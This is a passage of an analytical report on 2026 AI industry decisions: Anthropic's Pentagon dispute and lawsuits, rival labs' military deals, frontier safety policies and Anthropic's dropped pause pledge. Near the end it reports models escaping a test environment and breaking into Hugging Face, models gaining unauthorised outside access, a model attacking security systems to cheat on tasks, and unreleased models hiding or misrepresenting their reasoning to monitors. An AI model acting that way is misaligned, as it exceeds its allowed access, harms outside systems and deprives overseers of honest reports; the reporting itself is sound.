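The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its terms for AI suppliers in a strategy memorandum of 9 January. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He justified this with a version of the rivalry narrative, writing that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department should worry less about "imperfect alignment" (AI systems not reliably doing what people intend) than about moving too slowly. The department was willing to accept a high level of risk, and a supplier that agreed to its terms would take on some of that risk whatever its chief executive believed.

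Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to drop both prohibitions. Amodei refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence from a later court opinion.

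On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Governments use that label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage their customers, and Anthropic said no American company had publicly received it before. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

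Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes private emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that became public in one of the lawsuits. In them Amodei held to the same two limits he defended in public. These emails are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though people in a dispute know that a judge may read their emails.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

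Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper hearing. She also observed that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

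The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia can review decisions under that law. On 25 September a panel of that court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job, even with a good motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the word appears in a list with "sabotage", so Congress must have meant deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being officially designated a threat to national security.

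The two courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The appeals judges found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

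### What the other companies agreed to

xAI agreed first. By 23 February it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and it does not appear to have announced any limits of its own. OpenAI and Google took longer. A week before Anthropic's deadline, a senior official was confident that both would agree, but people familiar with the talks told Axios that this was far from certain, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported.

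OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are also Anthropic's exceptions. However, the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its limits mostly refer back to existing law and Pentagon policy.

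The weapons clause, for example, forbids the AI to direct weapons independently wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the clause may prohibit very little. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that a commander can meet this standard by deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the product. It runs the model only on cloud servers, keeps control of its own safety software and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Running the model only in the cloud is a greater obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link than for one that stays connected to a server.

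OpenAI obtained stronger wording on surveillance. Amodei had warned on 26 February that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

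Google signed its AI deal with the Pentagon on 27 April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

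| Company | Decision | Limits the company says it kept | How it could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Accepted by 23 February | None announced | No method announced |
| Anthropic | Refused on 26 February | No mass domestic surveillance; no fully autonomous weapons until they are reliable and properly overseen | By contract, or by not selling |
| OpenAI | Accepted on 27 February; amended on 2 March | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Contract, cloud-only delivery, its own safety software and staff |
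| Google | Accepted on 27 April | Advisory language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight | No veto; adjusts filters on request |

Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

The companies negotiated in different circumstances, which weakens the comparison between them. OpenAI and Google negotiated after seeing what happened to Anthropic, or while it was happening. Anthropic was also defending restrictions in an existing contract, while its competitors were trying to enter the classified market. The Pentagon may not have offered every company the same deal. OpenAI says it asked for its terms to be open to all AI companies, but Amodei said the compromise language sent to Anthropic contained phrases that cancelled the concession, such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". By the end of February the Pentagon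 urgently needed a replacement for Claude, so OpenAI may have had more bargaining power.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that military decisions should be made by people accountable to voters. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, Congress can forbid a lawful use of AI if it is unwise, but a supplier that does so replaces public judgement with its own. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, quotes Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael compares AI with aircraft, arguing that Boeing does not tell the Air Force where it may fly.

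There is also a practical argument that a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael said he had inherited a contract with 25 pages of restrictions. Michael recalled asking Anthropic what would happen if the military had two minutes to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and said the company told him to call. He acknowledged that Anthropic denies this. CDR Salamander was reminded of planning in Afghanistan, where allied governments lent troops but barred many of them from combat. Even if the missile conversation never happened, a force that must check its suppliers' rules before it acts will sometimes act too late.

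Anthropic said it had no hidden switch to turn Claude off. The appeals judges answered that it didn't need one, because it shapes how each new version behaves through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Michael also pointed to a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael concluded that the company might make its software stop working, while Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on the same ground, saying that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

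This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk. OpenAI also trains its own models, and its contract leaves it in full control of its safety software. If the ability to change a model's behaviour makes a supplier dangerous, then OpenAI is dangerous too, yet the Pentagon immediately signed a contract with it.

### Anthropic's case

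In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that a seller may decide what to sell, and that the department could buy from someone else if it disliked the terms. He offered to keep Claude running until a competitor was ready. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had never obstructed a mission.

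Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. He thinks the United States may eventually need them, but that current models would sometimes kill the wrong people. The manufacturer is in a good position to know this, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. The appeals judges had similar doubts about the technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei wants a person to decide whether a weapon fires because Claude is unpredictable, but Rao and Katsas saw that unpredictability as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust its supplier.

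Amodei also worries about who would control such weapons if they worked. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he imagined ten million drones under the command of one person or a small group. Replacing soldiers with drones may remove the many people who could refuse an unlawful order.

He would object to mass domestic surveillance even if the technology were perfect. A promise to use AI lawfully protects citizens only where legislators anticipated what AI can do. Buying a few location records on the open market may be harmless, but legislators did not consider whether the government should be able to combine billions of them into a file on every citizen, because nobody could do that at the time.

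Under Amodei's argument, a company decides when the law has fallen behind, a difficulty he accepts. He said in the same interview that arguments between a company and the Pentagon are not a tenable long-term solution and that Congress should set the limits. Until then, he thought Anthropic had to draw a line. The interviewer replied that Congress might never catch up with such fast-moving technology, which would make the temporary arrangement permanent. Amodei's advice to buy elsewhere was also less practical in February than it sounded, because no other model was yet running on the classified systems.

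### Where Karp draws the line

Karp told Mathews that the Pentagon should have wide licence to use AI products, but that technology companies should agree among themselves on what they won't do inside the United States. Amodei's limits depend on the type of use rather than the place, whichever agency is involved. The two approaches often lead to the same decision. Both would let the Pentagon use AI to plan operations abroad, and both could lead a company to refuse a domestic agency that wanted to monitor everyone.

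Amodei's rule clearly forbids letting the Pentagon use a company's AI to analyse data about Americans. Karp's position is less clear, because his trust in the military suggests that a company should allow this if it is lawful, but his concern about surveillance at home suggests that it might refuse. The two disagree more sharply about autonomous weapons. Karp would let the Pentagon decide whether to use AI in them, while Amodei would not yet sell it for that purpose.

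Karp's position on domestic restraint has so far been less costly than Amodei's. Palantir sells to domestic agencies as well as the armed forces, and in April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave it a contract worth about $30 million for software to help select and track people for deportation. Palantir could lose such work under an industry agreement with strict limits. Giving the Pentagon wide licence pleases Palantir's most important customer at no cost to the company.

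### Which explanation fits best?

Amodei and Karp share a belief in rivalry with China, so that belief cannot explain why Amodei refused and Karp sided with the Pentagon. Amodei began his statement of refusal by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries. In it, he also said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, acting on the belief had already cost Anthropic more than its whole Pentagon contract was worth.

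Karp mainly fears that the West will lack the strength and will to resist its enemies. Amodei shares this fear, but he also fears that democratic governments will use AI against their own citizens, as he wrote in an essay a month before the refusal. A reader of that essay could have predicted that he would hold out over domestic surveillance. They could have predicted less confidently that he would do so over autonomous weapons, where his objection was mainly that the product didn't work well enough. Neither exception has much to do with whether the West is in decline.

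But fear of abuse at home does not fully explain the refusal, because OpenAI says it has the same two red lines and a third. The two companies disagreed about how much protection they needed. OpenAI was satisfied that the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and that its own engineers would notice any violation. Amodei thought that much of what he feared was legal. The companies therefore disagreed about how far to trust the government and what the law already prohibited. Beliefs about these questions do not appear in most accounts of civilisational decline.

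Commercial interest offers a simpler explanation for the difference between Anthropic and Palantir. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's sales were running at roughly $10 billion a year, although it earned less than that over the calendar year. Its Pentagon contract would have been worth at most 2% of that $10 billion, even if the department had spent the full amount in a single year. US government customers provided about $1.86 billion, or 41%, of Palantir's $4.48 billion in revenue in 2025. In 2024, governments worldwide provided 55% of its revenue. Karp could hardly quarrel with the Pentagon as Amodei did without endangering Palantir.

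However, dependence on the customer does not explain what the AI laboratories did. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, and its Pentagon contract had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. If companies refuse when they can afford to, Google should have been the first to refuse. But companies can depend on governments in other ways. Google is fighting US government antitrust cases, and Musk's SpaceX relies on the Pentagon for launch contracts, including missions it won in April 2025 with an expected value of $5.9 billion. These interests may have given the companies more reason to agree than the AI contracts alone did.

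By refusing, Anthropic also risked more than the value of its contract. The Pentagon had already threatened the designation when Amodei refused. In March Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and it later said the designation had cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei may not have expected so large a loss. The day after refusing, he said the effect would be "fairly small", because he believed the law covered only the use of Claude in military contracts. Each statement suited its audience, since Amodei was reassuring customers in February and the company was showing a court in March that it needed urgent relief.

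Anthropic's position also had commercial benefits. Liang notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic competes for researchers who care about safety, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting it. If it had given way, it might have lost some of its own staff. But these benefits were much less certain than the punishment, and Anthropic did not change its position when the punishment came. This is one of the clearest recent cases of an AI company following a stated principle at substantial cost.

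Competition probably explains much of what the other companies did. Altman, Hassabis and Musk have very different views about the state of the West, yet their companies all accepted the clause. Each company could reason that the Pentagon would get AI from someone else if it refused, and Anthropic's refusal had left an opening in the market. If decline narratives had much influence on this choice, Google should have behaved differently from xAI, because Hassabis, its AI chief, shows no sign of believing one. The two companies differed only slightly. The Next Web reports that Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. xAI was the only leading AI laboratory to enter the contest fully, while OpenAI limited its part to translating voice commands into digital instructions. Hassabis and Musk had both signed a public pledge in 2018 never to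 take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, which would have led a reader to expect Google's withdrawal but not xAI's bid.

The case does not show how much the refusal was due to Amodei's beliefs rather than those of the people around him. His co-founders, employees and many of his investors chose Anthropic partly for its caution, and a different chief executive might have refused too.

### Google from 2018 to 2026

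Google's position on military AI has changed while Sundar Pichai has remained its chief executive. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon analyse drone video with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. A few months later Google dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles.

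In February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited uses. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They used the rivalry narrative, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. Yet when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use their work for military purposes.

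Hassabis may have changed his mind about the world after Russia invaded Ukraine and Chinese AI improved rapidly. But Google returned to military work before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google published the belief two years later, which therefore looks more like a justification than a cause. Donald Trump had also returned to office two weeks before Google changed its principles, so it had a political reason to change them then.

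The employees had less influence by 2026. About 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the classified contract, compared with the 4,000 who had protested over Maven, and Google signed the contract within a day or so. Google had also become harsher towards dissent. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Some of those who felt most strongly had therefore left, willingly or not, and others may have learned to keep quiet. This selection among staff over several years moved the company towards military contracts without any change in leadership.

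### Anduril and failing fast

Anduril was founded to make weapons, so it never faced a choice like Google's. The evidence about its attitude to risk comes from its testing. In Luckey's account of decline, the United States has forgotten how to produce weapons quickly and in quantity. This implies that the country should tolerate more failure in development in exchange for speed.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures in Anduril's systems. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's software stopped responding to commands, and Navy personnel warned afterwards of safety violations and a possible loss of life. A ground test damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's unmanned fighter jet. In August a test of its Anvil drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's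 Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that the drones crashed or missed their targets.

In its public defence, Anduril acknowledged that it fails often and said this was because it tests early, learns from what breaks and tries again. It said this method produces better weapons sooner than the slow procedures of older contractors.

That is a reasonable defence of a crash on an empty test range, but a poor one when other people bear the consequences. Engineers who find a fault on a range can fix it before battle, so a company with many failed tests may be more careful than one that seldom tests. But the sailors near the drone boats had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and Ukrainian soldiers discovered the faults in the Altius while relying on it in a war. A better measure of Anduril's risk tolerance is therefore how often its products fail after delivery, compared with those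 of other manufacturers, though no public figures allow a fair comparison.

Luckey's beliefs fit this record, but so do ordinary features of the business. Anduril develops many products with its own money before selling them, so every month of delay costs it directly, whereas the government often pays older contractors for their time. SpaceX, whose customers were mostly launching satellites, also became known for blowing up prototypes and learning from the failures.

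## Company decisions on testing, release and regulation

Engineers can learn from a drone that crashes on a test range, but an AI model may help someone make a pathogen, or break into another company's computers, before anyone has studied the fault. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have therefore all published frontier safety policies, and several have rewritten theirs as their models came closer to the limits set in them.

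### What the policies allow if a competitor moves first

In most of these policies, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it must have before releasing a model with that capability. Some companies also say what they would do if a competitor skipped the safeguards, which shows how much their own caution depends on their competitors' caution.

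OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the plainest clause. It states that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as quoted by AINews. OpenAI promised that before doing so it would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of its internal safety group.

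Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves its firmest promises for "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make the same argument, Anthropic promises to match their precautions, again delaying if necessary. But if a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. These rules roughly match the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows.

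In the February 2025 version of its policy, Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt the policy's measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's policy of the same month required the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. A dangerous Meta model could therefore be acceptable if a competitor's model was equally dangerous. xAI's August 2025 policy has numerical thresholds, but some are lenient. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, xAI would accept any rate of lying below one in two.

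The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, is the newest independent assessment of all five companies. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. It also found that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg disagree about a great deal, so competition is a better explanation than any one leader's philosophy for why all four of their companies weakened or dropped their pledges.

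### Late documents and low grades

Before 2026, American law did not require these companies to publish safety documents with a new model, so they could largely choose when to do so. Anthropic published a long safety report with Claude Opus 4 on the day of its release in May 2025. Google took three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI usually published its reports on release day, but took about three weeks for its deep research tool. It also released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Meta described its safety testing when it released Llama 4 but gave no scores for the most dangerous capabilities. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report six weeks later.

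These delays are now harder to use as evidence about leaders. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a company that publishes on time may simply be obeying the law. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute noted that all five companies published fuller policies as legal deadlines approached. xAI was among them, so oversight can improve a company's published policies regardless of its founder's beliefs about civilisation.

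Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the 2026 AI Safety Index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives xAI's score as 0.65, an F. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

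| Company | Its leader's narrative | What could loosen its safeguards | Safety documents in 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: rivalry with autocracies, and fear that democracies will abuse AI | A careless competitor close behind | Same day | 1st (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Altman: coming abundance, with rivalry in some texts | A competitor's high-risk release | Usually the same day; three weeks late for deep research | 2nd (2.28) |
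| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: science and cooperation, with some rivalry | Other developers not adopting similar measures | Three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3rd (2.01) |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: powerful AI for everyone, with some rivalry | A competitor's model posing the same danger | Same day, without key scores | 4th |
| xAI | Musk: falling birth rates and misplaced empathy threaten civilisation | No procedure ties thresholds to release | Six weeks late for Grok 4 | 7th (0.65) |

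The table gives only weak support to the strong claim. Musk is the only one of the five with a developed decline narrative, and his company has the worst record. But if beliefs had nothing to do with grades, his company would still have a one in five chance of coming last.

The result also depends on how one classifies the leaders, and with only five cases, moving one of them can change it. If they are ranked by how much danger they see in AI, from Amodei through Hassabis, Altman and Musk to Zuckerberg, the rank correlation with the index is 0.8, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A match at least that good would occur by chance about once in 15 tries. But Musk has been warning about AI for longer than most of the others, so another reader could reasonably rank him first, and the correlation would then fall to −0.1.

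The grades may be biased, because the institute campaigns for slower AI development and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. It is unlikely to be biased against Musk, however, who signed that letter and gave the institute $10 million in 2015. A more serious problem is that reviewers can grade only what they can see, so companies that publish a lot do well. A leader who writes long essays about danger probably also runs a company that publishes long safety reports, so leaders' narratives would correlate somewhat with grades even if the models were equally safe.

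The reviewers found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. They called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If they are right, predictions of a company's conduct based on its leader's speeches will often be wrong.

### Musk and xAI

Musk thinks civilisation is in danger, but also that AI could destroy it. In August 2024 he acted on the second belief by supporting SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. Musk called it a tough decision but said California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After legislators amended it, Amodei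 wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to xAI as well. But it would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing at the time and which had more to lose from new rules in 2024 than xAI, then barely a year old. His support is some evidence that he was sincere, but a choice more damaging to his own interests would be stronger evidence.

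xAI's own practice has been much less careful. It published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 of a meaningful safety team. It also pointed out that xAI published no tests of whether its models could automate AI research, which is the capability that most worries people who fear losing control of AI.

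Musk's decline narrative is more directly connected to Grok's behaviour than to any testing schedule. Part of his complaint about the "woke mind virus" is that training an AI to be politically correct is dangerous because it teaches the AI to lie. In early July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the worst posts and apologised three days after the launch, blaming instructions that had encouraged Grok to offend people and to echo other users' tone.

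In this case, a leader's view of what is wrong with the West affected how his company configured a product, which then failed in a way that ordinary testing might have caught. This illustrates the weak claim better than anything in xAI's formal policy. Commercial interest is still a possible explanation, because a chatbot that gives answers others are built to avoid also stands out in a crowded market.

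Musk seems to accept rules about catastrophe and resist most others, which fits the same belief. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all three, while Meta signed none. At the end of the year xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

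That still does not explain why xAI does so little about catastrophe itself. The company started late and had to catch up, and the race models predict that some laggards will cut corners. But Meta was also behind, and its ranking improved while xAI's fell. Musk may also think the danger is large and accept it anyway. He said in July 2025 that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, and he may have meant it.

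### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Comparing companies makes it hard to separate the influence of their leaders from the other differences between them. Studying one company over time under the same leader removes many of those differences, and Anthropic's policy has the best public record for this kind of study.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic kept that commitment when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes an "entente strategy" for democracies, the same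 month, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the rivalry narrative and a promise to pause.

The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. That update removed a requirement to protect models at the third safety level against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that level to a model for the first time. It explained that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model rather than from an employee stealing one. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it would have had to meet it.

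On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
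- Governments had done less than it hoped, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

The new policy adds the argument that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also says that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument would apply even if all the careless competitors were American, so it does not depend on China.

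This change came as the promise to pause grew more likely to restrict Anthropic's work. In 2023 the company's models were nowhere near the higher thresholds, so the promise had no practical effect. By 2026 they were close enough that it might soon have stopped Anthropic's work. Neither a decline narrative nor the rivalry narrative explains the change. Amodei held the same view of foreign rivals before and after it, so that view cannot by itself be the explanation.

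The same day, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop his limits on military use. Anthropic's argument about competitors would have justified giving in, because other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon, but Amodei refused. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic will give up a customer for its principles but not its place at the frontier. This fits one of the conditions for the weak claim, that belief matters more when a choice does not threaten the company's survival.

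The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by laboratories worthless. The Future of Life Institute wants the pause commitment back. In Anthropic's defence, an honest retreat was better than a promise it expected to break, and the new policy adds duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it wants to go ahead largely because competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

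In a later revision in April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of these reports. But in July it narrowed the definition of a highly capable model, so AI that makes research dramatically faster no longer counts if other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress steady. The promises to delay and some of the outside reviews take effect when a model meets that definition, so the narrower wording postpones them.

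### Which company paused

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It kept some larger runs on hold until 28 August, while it tightened security and monitoring. It also delayed a new model, Astra, which it later judged the first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

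Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company mistakenly gave them internet access. But days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". Amodei writes far more about danger than Altman, so a reader of their essays would have expected Anthropic to pause first.

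An accident seems to explain OpenAI's pause better than a worldview does. Staff pressure may also have contributed, since several senior safety people had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused.

OpenAI used tests based on the Hugging Face incident to support its decision to go ahead with Astra. The tests gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision. It was rewriting the threshold document at the same time (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*,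 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes.

A company can also decide not to release a model but still use it internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but was using heavily inside the company for coding, data generation and tasks that AI agents carry out. Outsiders who count only releases would see caution, even though Anthropic was using the model to speed up its own work.

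By November this was a common worry inside both companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers had found the unreleased models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep them inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

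OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

Employees who knew what releasing these models would mean said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and nobody in Mills's account blames a belief about the decline of the West. These accounts may exaggerate how widespread the fear is, because worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. They still help us judge the rival explanations, because the sources work close to the decisions.

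### OpenAI's changing view of regulation

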